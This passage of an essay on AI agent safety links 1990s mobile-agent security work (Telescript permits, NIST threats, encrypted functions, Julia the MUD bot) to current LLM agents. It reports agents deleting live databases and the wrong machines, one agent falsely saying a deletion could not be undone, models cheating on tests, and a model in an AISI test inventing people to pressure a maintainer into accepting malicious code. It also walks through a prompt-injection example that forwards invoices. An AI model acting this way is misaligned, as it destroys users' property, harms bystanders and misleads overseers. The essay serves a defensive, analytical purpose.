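Language models have removed much of the difficulty of interpreting prohibitions. An LLM agent can usually tell that erasing the contents of a thesis file is as bad as deleting the file, even without a rule about empty files. But no part of the model is required to check each action against a prohibition before the action runs.

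In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The project was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to a news article in AI Incident Database's *Report 5578*, and had done so repeatedly, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*.

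The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a way to roll back a project, including its database changes, to an earlier checkpoint. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried this despite the agent's advice and got his data back. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to acting without authorization, but because it had been wrong about the rollback, its account of its own reasons is not reliable.

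Replit had made a checkpoint in advance, which served the same purpose as the tape copy in the softbot example. It saved the data even though the agent broke its instructions and did not know the copy could be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company's fixes focused on the agent's environment by separating databases and making rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

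Vanlightly describes a similar case a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted the wrong virtual machines during internal testing. Asked to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, the model did not find them where it looked and deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. Hyrax (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was too eager to finish, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

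The old softbot could have destroyed a file that nobody had protected, but it would not have deleted machine 5 when told to delete machine 1. Deleting machine 5 does not achieve the goal, so a sound planner would never have put it in the plan. The softbot would have reported that it could not carry out the order.

Newer models take fewer destructive actions in tests. Anthropic published safety results for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test for destructive actions 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the time, and Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. In a harder test, Anthropic took coding sessions that contained a destructive action and had the models choose the next step again. Opus 4.6 failed 40% to 48% of the time and Mythos Preview roughly 15% to 25%, according to hugobowne's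 *Claude Code*. Anthropic picked these sessions because something had gone wrong in them, so the failure rates are far higher than a user should expect in ordinary work.

Even the lowest failure rate, 0.8%, is not very reassuring for an agent that works all day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one destructive action in 100 such situations is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

### A test that reached bystanders

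In these cases the agents damaged their own users' property. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted on the real Internet against people or organisations unconnected with it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

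In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. But AISI noted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because AISI wanted to measure what the models were capable of and had given the agents Internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly implied that there was no permitted way to succeed. However, agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

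AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, explaining that it had not been clear before that models with safety training needed such an instruction. AISI faced Weld and Etzioni's problem of listing harms in advance, but on a much larger scale. Nobody had to forbid their softbot to invent people, because its library contained no action for doing so. An LLM agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do online, which is more than anyone can list.

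### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's first statement, on 4 August, called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was more specific at the end of the month. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers three earlier incidents in another company's test environment, blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The other was motivated reasoning, in which a model may carry on by explaining away evidence that its targets are real.

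Reminding an agent that it could hurt real people seems to work much better before it has started on a harmful course than afterwards. Anthropic replayed the worst run from AISI's test many times without a real Internet connection, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results. When the replays started early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that real people might be harmed. When the replays started with the attack already under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of them, and in 5% if the text made clear that it was dealing with real developers.

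AISI's own investigation was less encouraging about reminders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Unlike Asimov's robot with the glass of milk, which did not know what it was doing, Mythos 5 could state the harm correctly and cause it anyway, so giving an agent more information will not always be enough.

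Anthropic suspects that training is part of the cause. Some practice tasks reward a model for cheating or can only be solved by cheating. To test the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations it became willing to attack other people's systems to succeed. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go nearly as far. This is good evidence that bad training can weaken a model's restraint, though Anthropic does not believe it is the only cause.

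Newer Claude models do better. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal model began the attack in at most 13% of replays. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a different Anthropic assessment, which found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. AISI warned that the newer models also state more often that they are being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations.

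Progress also varies between companies. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the newer OpenAI model overstepped more often than two of its predecessors.

### Learned restraint or outside controls?

Most of Anthropic's immediate changes did not depend on the model's judgment. It now asks outside testers to run agents in an isolated environment with no Internet access by default, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the agent so they can stop it as soon as it leaves the permitted scope. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. AISI (2026) likewise wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

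An explicit instruction is the closest thing to a dont-disturb constraint that most users can write. It helps, but the agent can still disobey it. Lemkin's instructions failed completely even though they were clear. In an Anthropic test using impossible coding tasks, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% of the time when the prompt discouraged cheating.

A permission is closer to what Weld and Etzioni had in mind, because a program outside the model enforces it. If an agent's account cannot write to the live database, the agent cannot change the data there, however it interprets a freeze. But somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may access or change, and a permission is often too coarse. An agent that may delete temporary files in a folder can usually also delete the only copy of a paper that someone has left there.

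Backups can limit the damage from a careless agent even if no one predicts which action will be harmful. Suppose that restoring from a backup fails 1% of the time, independently of what the agent does. An agent that destroys something in 25% of risky situations then causes a permanent loss in 0.25% of them, less than a third of the rate for an agent that destroys something in only 0.8% of them but has no backup. This protection depends on the agent being unable to delete the backups, so they need to be stored where it has no access.

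The software environment an agent works in can provide some of this protection without asking the user more questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for coding agents. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did with the usual setup and needed fewer interactions with the user.

These measures do little to protect bystanders. Restoring a database can reverse a deletion but not a message that a stranger has already read. Isolation protects bystanders best, since an agent without Internet access cannot bother anyone online. It is a sensible rule for tests of dangerous abilities and for programming jobs that need only a copy of the user's files. But an agent that answers mail or buys tickets has to reach other people. Its user can limit whom it contacts but cannot foresee everything it might write.

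Learned restraint matters most in that remaining area, where the agent needs real access and nobody has listed the harms. A careful model can help there in a way that Weld and Etzioni's planner could not. For files and databases, safeguards such as backups should come before learned restraint, because the harms are easy to name and the remedies are easy to apply. A user who relies on the model's good sense when a backup is available is taking an unnecessary risk.

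## How can an agent and its host be protected from each other?

Backups and permissions work when the user controls the computer the agent runs on. Users of mobile agents didn't have that control, because the agent ran on somebody else's machine, often one belonging to a shop it was supposed to bargain with. Researchers made much more progress on protecting hosts from these agents than on protecting the agents from their hosts.

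### Why anyone wanted programs to travel

In the mid-1990s a home computer often shared the household's only telephone line with voice calls. White pointed out that a computer using a mobile agent had to connect only twice, to send the agent off and to take it back, and could hang up in between, however long the job took. He expected handheld devices to benefit even more, because their wireless links were slower and more expensive.

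White thought it mattered more in the long run that agents let users add functions to a server without the operator's help. The agent that deletes old files from a distant server, for example, in effect adds a command the server's operator never installed. No customer of an online service like America Online could persuade the company to install her software, but with agents she would not have to. This was the main attraction of mobile agents and also the main danger, because operators would no longer choose which programs ran on their machines.

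*Back to the Future*, an essay on what Telescript can teach the builders of today's AI agents, retells an example from General Magic's February 1995 prospectus of how customers might use such an agent. Chris needs to go to Boston on business and creates an agent that holds the travel dates, some airline preferences and a Visa card number. The agent then carries the card number and other details to a "place" run by an airline.

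Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum of IBM weighed the reasons for and against mobile agents in a paper that Chess announced to a mailing list in March 1995. They too counted reduced communication among the advantages, but it was doubtful whether that was enough. Even some developers of mobile agents later conceded that ordinary methods could do any single job just as efficiently, so the case for agents rested on having one framework that could serve many jobs.

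Majewski (1995), a computer systems engineer at the University of Virginia, replied to Chess two days later. He thought security was the main argument against mobile agents and expected that argument to disappear. People were already downloading programs from the network, he wrote, and hardly anyone checked the code for viruses. They relied on sources they trusted, which could work only while the community was small. Everybody would therefore soon need programming languages that could run a stranger's code safely, with or without mobile agents, and once those languages existed there would be little reason to keep agents out.

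He was right that restrictions were needed. Web browsers now run strangers' code on almost every page, within limits of the kind he wanted. But his argument covered only the danger to the host, and a safe language doesn't protect an agent from a dishonest host.

### Telescript's permits

Telescript relied on identity and limits. Every agent had an "authority", the person or organisation it represented, which it could not hide or falsify. The system checked this authority whenever an agent moved from one operator's computers to another's, and refused entry if the proof was not good enough. White thought this would also help against viruses, which depend on anonymity.

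The permit limited which actions the agent could take, such as creating other agents, and capped its lifetime and computing power. The system blocked any action the permit didn't allow and enforced the caps by destroying the agent.

Three parties could each issue a permit: the agent's own authority, the operator of the region (a group of computers under one operator) and the place the agent was visiting. The agent could do only what all three allowed. With invented numbers, this might look as follows:

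| Permit from | Lifetime | Computation | May create other agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 600 seconds | 50 units | Yes |
| The region | 300 seconds | 80 units | Yes |
| The place | 400 seconds | 100 units | No |
| *In effect* | *300 seconds* | *50 units* | *No* |

When the agent left, the restrictions of that place and region ended, and those of its destination applied. An agent could not get around its limits by making copies of itself, because it had to share its allowance with any agents it created and could not give them abilities it lacked.

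An agent could also put itself under a temporary permit. In White's example, a shopping agent did this to make sure it got home. It allowed itself 90% of its time and computation for shopping and kept the rest for the return trip. If it reached the limit, the system notified it instead of destroying it, and the agent then set off for home.

Permits were a good answer to runaway programs, but they limited the agent's use of the host's machine and did not control the quality of its decisions. The agent's own data included the highest price it would accept, which put the agent at risk. White's agent visits a warehouse, checks the price of a product and waits there if it is too high. The warehouse secretly cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month. If the product costs $100 and the agent will accept $90 or less, the price falls to $95, then to $90.25 and then to $85.74, which is low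 enough for the agent to accept.

Telescript prevented other programs from reading the agent's private data. But the warehouse's operator also ran the Telescript engine, the program that carried out every instruction and enforced that rule. An operator who modified the engine could read the $90 figure, lower the price to exactly that and keep the other $4.26.

### Four kinds of threat

In August 1994, somebody asked a mailing list about security for intelligent agents on networks. Timothy Finin, who was working on KQML, a language for messages between agents, answered, "I don't think much has been done." He wrote that Telescript's designers had thought about security but seemed concerned mainly with calming fears that an agent might do mischief or bring in a virus. Another contributor, who signed as Bob (1994), asked in *security and intelligent agents across networks* whether an agent could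 cause changes in other agents. If so, he suggested, people would need records of what had happened and a way to return to an earlier state.

Five years later the subject had an official guide. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, as Special Publication 800-19. They sorted the threats by who attacks whom:

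| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent against host | The agent uses up the host's computing power, or copies data it has no right to see |
| Host against agent | The host reads the agent's negotiating strategy, or changes "sell" to "buy" |
| Agent against agent | One agent poses as a well-known shop and collects credit card numbers from others |
| Outsiders against host | Someone intercepts an order to buy and sends it again several times |

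Jansen and Karygiannis noted that many of these threats were old. Anyone who ran a program from an unknown floppy disk took a similar risk. Mobile agents made the risks larger, because a host had to accept programs that came from outside its organisation and that nobody inside had reviewed. An agent could also do damage without being malicious, since a programming mistake could overload a host just as an attack could.

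### Why the dishonest host is the hardest problem

A host can inspect, restrict and stop a visiting agent, but the agent has no comparable power over the host. The host carries out each of the agent's instructions and can watch, copy or change anything the agent holds in readable form. It can also refuse to run the agent, run it several times with different inputs, or report a false result. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle wrote in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* that protecting an agent from its host seemed to be the hardest security problem that mobile agents raised.

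Ordinary encryption protects an agent while it travels, but the host normally has to decrypt the agent to run it. The agent also cannot reliably check itself for tampering, because the check would run on the machine that did the tampering. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, an agent cannot prevent a host from misbehaving but may be able to detect the misbehavior.

A host can learn about an agent's owner without opening the agent's data. If Chris's agent talks to a travel agency, the host can guess that Chris will soon be away from home. Jansen and Karygiannis imagined the host passing this guess on to a suitcase manufacturer, or to burglars.

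The problem gets worse when an agent visits several hosts. The user can sign the agent before sending it out, and the first host it visits can use the signature to check that nobody altered it on the way. By the time the agent reaches the next host, it also contains whatever the first one added, which the user's signature does not cover. If the agent returns with wrong results after ten stops, it may be impossible to find out which host was responsible.

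### Protecting the host

Methods for protecting the host developed from ordinary computer security. The most useful was the sandbox, an enclosed area where untrusted code can run without touching anything else. One version rewrites the code before it runs so that it can read and write only its own section of memory. Java examined downloaded code before running it, kept it apart from trusted code while it ran, and sent its requests for files or network connections through a "security manager" that could refuse them.

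A component like this security manager must be impossible for code to bypass or alter, and small enough for people to analyse and test. Somebody must still choose rules that are loose enough for the agent to do its job but strict enough for the sandbox to protect the host. Java at the time also could not track how much memory, processor time and network capacity each part of a program used. An agent in a Java sandbox might therefore be unable to read a single file and still bring the host to a standstill by using too much of these resources. A Telescript permit was meant to prevent this.

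With signed code, the author or user signs a short fingerprint of the program with a secret key, so that the host can check who signed the program and whether it has changed since. A signature doesn't show that the program is safe, but Jansen and Karygiannis observed that many users of Authenticode, Microsoft's signing system, had started to treat one as a reason to trust the software. They warned that this could end in disaster. They would have preferred an independent reviewer to sign the code, but experience with evaluating secure computers suggested that good reviews were hard to get in reasonable time. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* makes the related complaint that designers in security research kept relying on "trusted" components and hardly ever defined the word.

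Proof-carrying code offered the strongest guarantee. The host publishes a safety rule, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The program's author sends it with a formal proof that it follows the rule. Finding the proof may take a lot of work, but checking it is straightforward. After checking it, the host can run the program without further supervision. The host does not need to know or trust the author. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the rule.

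By 1999 researchers had made this work for memory safety and hoped to do the same for limits on resources. Proofs could be very long, and authors needed better tools for producing them. Like the softbot's constraints, a proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down, so a program that never reads forbidden memory can still order 400 theatre tickets.

### Protecting the agent

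The simplest protection was to send an agent out with nothing worth stealing. Jansen and Karygiannis suggested splitting a purchase between two agents. A "window-shopping" agent visits shops to check prices and stock. It cannot pay or sign anything, so losing it would do its owner little harm. When it finds a suitable offer, a second agent, which stays on its home host, completes the purchase with the owner's secret key. The hosts the travelling agent visited would not have received Chris's card number, except for any details the final seller needed to take payment.

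The window shopper still has to bring back quotations that no other shop has tampered with. Suppose the first shop quotes $12 for a CD and the second quotes $15. The second shop has a motive to remove or change the first quotation. One remedy is to give the agent a different secret key for each shop. The agent uses the key to calculate a code from the quotation, then destroys the key before moving on, so the next shop can't change the $12 and produce a matching code. The owner keeps copies of all the keys and uses them to check the codes when the agent returns. This fails if the first shop copies the later keys while the agent is there and then works with a shop further along the route. A later method avoids this weakness by having each shop sign its own entry and link it to all the earlier entries and to the identity of the next shop.

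Execution tracing, a more ambitious method, requires each host to record the agent's steps and sign those that depend on information from the host. The host keeps the record and sends on a fingerprint of it. If the agent's owner later suspects a problem, they can ask for the full record, check it against the fingerprint and work through the agent's program to see whether the steps were correct.

The records could become enormous, and nobody would look at them unless a result seemed suspicious. A host could also run the program faithfully but give it false information. If a shop falsely tells the agent that no cheaper seats are available, the trace will correctly show that the agent received this answer and bought the expensive ones. All of these methods work only after the event, so they are useful if the host is a known business that fears for its reputation or can be made to pay, but much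 less useful if it has disappeared with the money.

Another idea was to send several copies of the agent along different routes and accept the result that most of them brought back. This can work for a calculation if most hosts are honest, but it is a poor way to buy a theatre ticket, because each copy may buy one.

### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin challenged the assumption that a host must understand a program to run it. They proposed encrypting the function that the agent computes so that the host can calculate with it and produce an encrypted answer.

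The linear case shows how this works. Suppose that the function is *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the owner's secrets and *x* is a number that the host supplies. The agent might be scoring offers, for instance, with *x* as the length of a guarantee in years. The method needs a form of encryption, E, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Multiplying *x* copies of E(*a*) together then gives an encryption of *ax*, and multiplying the result by E(*b*) adds *b*:

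```
E(a)^x × E(b) = E(ax + b)
```

The owner encrypts *a* and *b*, keeps the decryption key and sends the agent out with only E(*a*) and E(*b*). The host puts in its own *x*, does the multiplications and returns the result, which only the owner can decrypt.

A scheme that Pascal Paillier published a year later has the necessary property, and it can be tried with small numbers. Let the public key be 35. All calculations then use the remainder after division by 35², or 1,225. The scheme mixes a random number into each encryption, so every value has many possible encrypted forms. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, one possible pair is E(3) = 683 and E(4) = 1,062. A host with *x* = 5 calculates:

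```
683^5 × 1062  leaves the remainder 66 when divided by 1225
```

The owner decrypts 66 and gets 19, which is 3 × 5 + 4. The host has seen only 683, 1,062 and 66. (With a key as small as 35 it could easily work out the rest, so real keys have hundreds of digits.)

The method hides the agent's secrets from the host but doesn't hide the host's secrets from the agent's owner. An owner who knows that *a* is 3, *b* is 4 and the answer is 19 can work out that *x* was 5. The method also can't stop the host from entering a false *x* or refusing to run the agent.

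A more serious drawback is that the agent can't act on an answer it can't read. If its rule is to buy when the score is above 15, neither the agent nor the shop can tell whether a result of 66 meets that rule. The agent has to take the result home or send it there, which defeats part of the purpose of travelling.

Jansen and Karygiannis described a way around this for signatures. The encrypted function could be a signing procedure, so the agent could sign an order without revealing the key. But a host could run the procedure to get a signature without knowing the key, so the function would also have to restrict what it could sign. They called the technique very powerful but noted that replay and other attacks remained possible.

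Sander and Tschudin's method handled polynomials, of which *ax* + *b* is one of the simplest. In 2009, when few people were still sending agents out to shop, Craig Gentry showed how to compute any function on encrypted data, though doing so took an enormous amount of computing time.

### The agents stayed at home

Mobile agents never became a common way to build software. Connections became faster and permanent, which removed White's first reason for sending programs out, and websites began to offer services that programs could use remotely. NIST withdrew its guide in August 2018, explaining that technology had become much more complex than the environment the guide described.

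An LLM agent usually stays on its user's computer or on a machine belonging to the company that provides it, and exchanges messages with websites and other services. A shop can therefore no longer open the agent and read the highest price it will pay. But a dishonest host is still a risk, because whoever runs the model can see everything the agent sends to it, which may include private mail and company documents. Users mostly deal with this risk by choosing a company they trust and relying on its contract and reputation. Jansen and Karygiannis had roughly this in mind when they suggested that banks might offer agents and insure their customers against losses.

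The greater danger now comes from what the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains a sentence telling the agent to send the latest invoices to another address. The user would see odd text, but the agent may treat the sentence as an instruction. If it can send mail, it may send the invoices before anybody has read the summary. Web pages, shared documents and product reviews can contain such instructions too.

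A sandbox is therefore less help against prompt injection than against a hostile program. White's shopping agent could not have this problem with the warehouse catalogue. It read a product's price as a number and compared it with another number, and its language kept program and data separate, so no price could become an instruction. A language model has no such separation and has to infer from wording and context which text to obey. The injected instruction is also for something the agent is allowed to do. A sandbox stops a program from sending mail without permission, but this agent has permission because its user wants it to answer mail.

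Finin had noticed an early form of the problem in 1994. Researchers usually divided agents into those that sent each other statements and those that sent each other programs to run, and the second kind looked more dangerous. He pointed out that the difference was smaller in practice, since even a statement could ask the receiving agent to add a rule to its store of knowledge. A programmer could decide whether an agent of that time accepted such requests. Developers of LLM agents can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, but they cannot simply turn off its ability to follow them.

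### The confused deputy

Computer security already had a name, the "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into misusing its own authority. Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in that directory.

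The same directory contained a file of the company's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave that name to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The customer was not allowed to change the billing records, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

It is hard to say which line of the compiler's code was wrong. The compiler could not reject every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. It could have checked for the billing file by name, but then someone would have had to update the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concluded that the trouble arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to keep them separate.

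Tymshare first added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. This would have solved the case of the billing file, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities, and there were permissions other than file access. Hardy preferred a system built on capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses only that one. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name doesn't help.

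An LLM agent that reads mail is a deputy of this kind. It has the user's authority to open files and send messages, which the writer of an incoming message lacks. If the agent follows an instruction in the message, the writer gets to use that authority. Hardy's compiler was easier to repair in one respect, because it was always clear which file name the customer had supplied. When a model has read a request and twenty messages, all of them may influence the action it produces.

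Capabilities can still help, as long as a program outside the model grants them. If the user writes "send the report to Ana", that program can allow one message, with the report attached, to Ana's address. An instruction hidden in the report may lead the model to try another address, but the program will block the attempt. Some research designs also divide the work between two models. One plans the steps from the user's request alone, while the other reads the untrusted material and can return information but cannot use any tools.

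This works best when the user's request settles what the agent should do. If the request is "do whatever Ana asks for in her message", the message has to influence the agent's actions, and permissions can't fully distinguish Ana's instructions from those of someone who has broken into her account. Designers have to give up either some safety or some of the tasks that make the agent useful.

Filtering out suspicious text and training a model to ignore it both avoid this choice, but neither guarantees protection. A low failure rate in tests is also less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker, unlike a careless agent, looks for the weak point in a safeguard. The attacker can reword a message after each failure, then send the version that works to everyone who has the same agent.

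### Add-ons from strangers

Majewski's remark about trusted sources applies almost unchanged to add-ons for LLM agents. An add-on is a package that a user installs to give an agent a new ability, such as booking rooms or using a particular accounting program. It may contain code, written instructions for the model, or both. Many add-ons come from online marketplaces, where anyone may be able to publish, and few users read what they install.

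A malicious add-on fits the NIST guide's first category, an agent that attacks its host. The host is now the user's own computer, and the add-on is the visiting program. The add-on may be more dangerous than a mobile agent would have been. A Telescript host was designed to run unfamiliar programs and gave them narrow permits, whereas an add-on often has whatever access the user has already given the agent.

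The old defences work on the code in such a package. A sandbox can keep it away from files it doesn't need, and a signature shows who published it and whether anyone has altered it. Written instructions are harder to control. No one can formally prove that an English sentence is safe, because its effect depends on the model that processes it and the rest of the conversation. A reviewer can look for instructions that don't fit the add-on's stated purpose, such as a request for passwords in a calendar add-on. But careful reviews are slow, as Jansen and Karygiannis described in 1999, and a marketplace gains from having many add-ons quickly. The marketplace should at least require each add-on to declare which files, services and tools it needs, and enforce that list when the add-on runs.

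### Which old defences still help

Telescript's permits would work well for today's agents. A program outside the model can limit how long an agent runs, how many messages it sends and which services it contacts. These limits apply whether the agent would exceed them by mistake or because of an injected instruction. The rule that an agent must share its allowance with any agents it starts is especially useful now that LLM agents can start helpers. Without it, an agent allowed to send ten messages could start ten helpers and have them send a hundred.

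The window shopper is an even better model. An agent that compares prices on unfamiliar websites doesn't need a card number or access to the user's mail. It can report what it found to a separate component, which knows what the user wanted and can make the purchase. That component should accept only a few fixed items, such as the shop, the product and the price. If it is another language model and receives the first agent's full notes, it can also receive an injected instruction.

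Verifying identity has turned out to protect less than White hoped. A signed message from a known company is less likely to contain an attack than an anonymous one, but an honest website may carry an attack in a stranger's comment, and a colleague may unknowingly forward a harmful document. Encrypted functions protect an agent's secrets from its host but do nothing about harmful content the agent reads.

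Path histories, one of the less famous ideas in the NIST guide, may be worth reviving. Each host added a signed entry to a record of where the agent had been. The next host could read the record and give the agent fewer privileges if it had passed through a host it didn't trust. An LLM agent doesn't move between hosts, but the program that runs its tools can record where each piece of text came from. Once the agent has read a stranger's web page, the program could withdraw the agent's permission to send private files for the rest of that task.

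Such a rule would sometimes be inconvenient. A user who asks an agent to read a supplier's invoice and pay it would have to confirm the payment, because the invoice came from outside. Asking for confirmation is reasonable, since the user can check the amount and the account number and may well know whether the supplier has used that account before.

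## Does an agent tell people what it is and whom it serves?

A request for confirmation helps only if the user can trust its contents and knows whose interests it serves. Researchers in the 1990s had already seen people make the more basic mistake of not realising they were dealing with a program.

### Julia

In January 1990 a program called Julia began logging in to MUDs, text-based online worlds where players typed commands to walk around and talk to each other. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it. According to *Entertaining Agents*, Julia could answer questions about the layout of a MUD, pass notes, sing songs and play the card game Hearts. It looked like any other character to the players, and if asked, it described itself as a platinum blonde with green eyes.

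Lenny Foner, a researcher at MIT, studied how people reacted to the program Julia. In *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*, Foner (1993) admits that he depended on it himself. When he was new to one of the worlds it visited, which had 1,605 rooms, he used Julia to find his way. He trusted its directions more than other players' and was less reluctant to interrupt it than to interrupt them.

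Mauldin also entered Julia in a competition based on the Turing test, where judges try to tell programs from people. Julia normally gave its real age, which in one log was two years and six months. After Mauldin switched on "contest mode", it answered that it was 21 years and six months old. Whether Julia told the truth about itself therefore depended on a setting its operator controlled.

A player whom Mauldin called Barry spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce Julia, which was not in contest mode. Foner wasn't sure "whether Julia passed a Turing test here or Barry failed one." Barry kept asking how it could type so fast, and several times it replied that its map wasn't working. When he asked whether it was real, it answered that it was as real as he was. He finally asked some other players, and one told him that the answers were all macros, meaning stored responses.

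Foner interviewed a player called Lara, who had met Julia a few days earlier and taken it for a hockey fan who, oddly, had never heard of the Stanley Cup. She tried to be patient, wondered whether Julia had a disability, and eventually started avoiding the conversations. When the repeated questions made her realize Julia was a program, she became curious and enjoyed testing it. But she told Foner she would want to know whether she was talking to a real person, because trying to befriend a program would be wasted effort.

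Foner concluded that pretending to be human had made Julia less useful to Lara, who saw a boring person rather than a machine with abilities she had yet to discover. He still thought a human manner helped overall, even with people who knew Julia was a program. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that a program can talk naturally without hiding what it is.

Experienced players looked for bots by checking the list of who was online for the character that had been connected longest and was hardly ever idle, a position they called the "'bot spot". They also warned each other. A woman who already knew that Julia was a bot reported that about half the players she met in two or three hours told her anyway. Newcomers like Lara were the least likely to know any of this, although they needed it most.

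### When the law requires disclosure

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, would not have helped Barry, because Julia wasn't selling anything or campaigning for anyone. The law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote, and an operator can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closer to Barry's situation, because it requires a notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human.

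Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The duty does not apply where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception may be hard to apply, since an experienced player could spot Julia from a list of names, while Lara talked to Julia more than once without realising it was a program.

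These rules deal with Lara's complaint, but they don't require an agent to reveal who sent it or who profits from its advice. General consumer law in many countries forbids hidden advertising, which partly covers the question of who profits.

### Lanier's case against agents

A user may know that an agent is a program and still be wrong about whom it serves. In *Agents of Alienation*, Jaron Lanier (1995), a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He expected that once people saw the world through agents, advertising would become "the art of controlling agents, through bribing, hacking, whatever". He also thought that agents would be more alike than people are, so they would narrow what their users saw. An agent might classify a user interested in Balinese ritual as someone who liked travel, and recommend a travel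 game show.

Lanier worried less about these practical problems than about what agents would do to their users. In his account, people first defer to a program because somebody has told them it is smart. They start to think of it as a person, then of themselves as being like the program, and finally they limit themselves to the categories it contains. An agent makes this worse because it also contains a model of its user. He wrote, for example, that owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, made it look clever by adapting their notes and tasks to suit it.

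He offered little evidence for this beyond his own observation, and people adapt to many tools without becoming lesser beings, as they do when they learn to type. His point about categories is stronger, because users can't object to how an agent has classified them if they can't see the classification.

Lanier considered the reply that users could be allowed to see and edit the agent's profile of them. "Of course that would satisfy me!" he wrote, but he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. In his view, the difference between an agent and an editable filter existed only in the user's mind. He recommended Eudora as a better model, the mail software that Pattie Maes's group had used with its Maxims agent.

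The definition works reasonably well for a program that chooses news stories, but badly for one that buys things or writes to strangers, because those actions have effects regardless of what the user believes about the program.

### What makes a user less free?

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who studied the ethics of computing, asked a similar question in a form designers could use. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), they observed that researchers already judged agents by criteria such as competence, reliability and trust, and they proposed the user's autonomy as another criterion. They had defined autonomy in *User Autonomy* (1996) as the ability to act on one's own decisions, "guided by one's own reasons, desires, and goals".

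One of their examples was a colleague, Jim, whose new video-conferencing equipment had no off switch for the camera or the microphone. He attached an index card that he could flip down over the camera lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone. The equipment worked well, but it gave him no way to be sure nobody was watching or listening.

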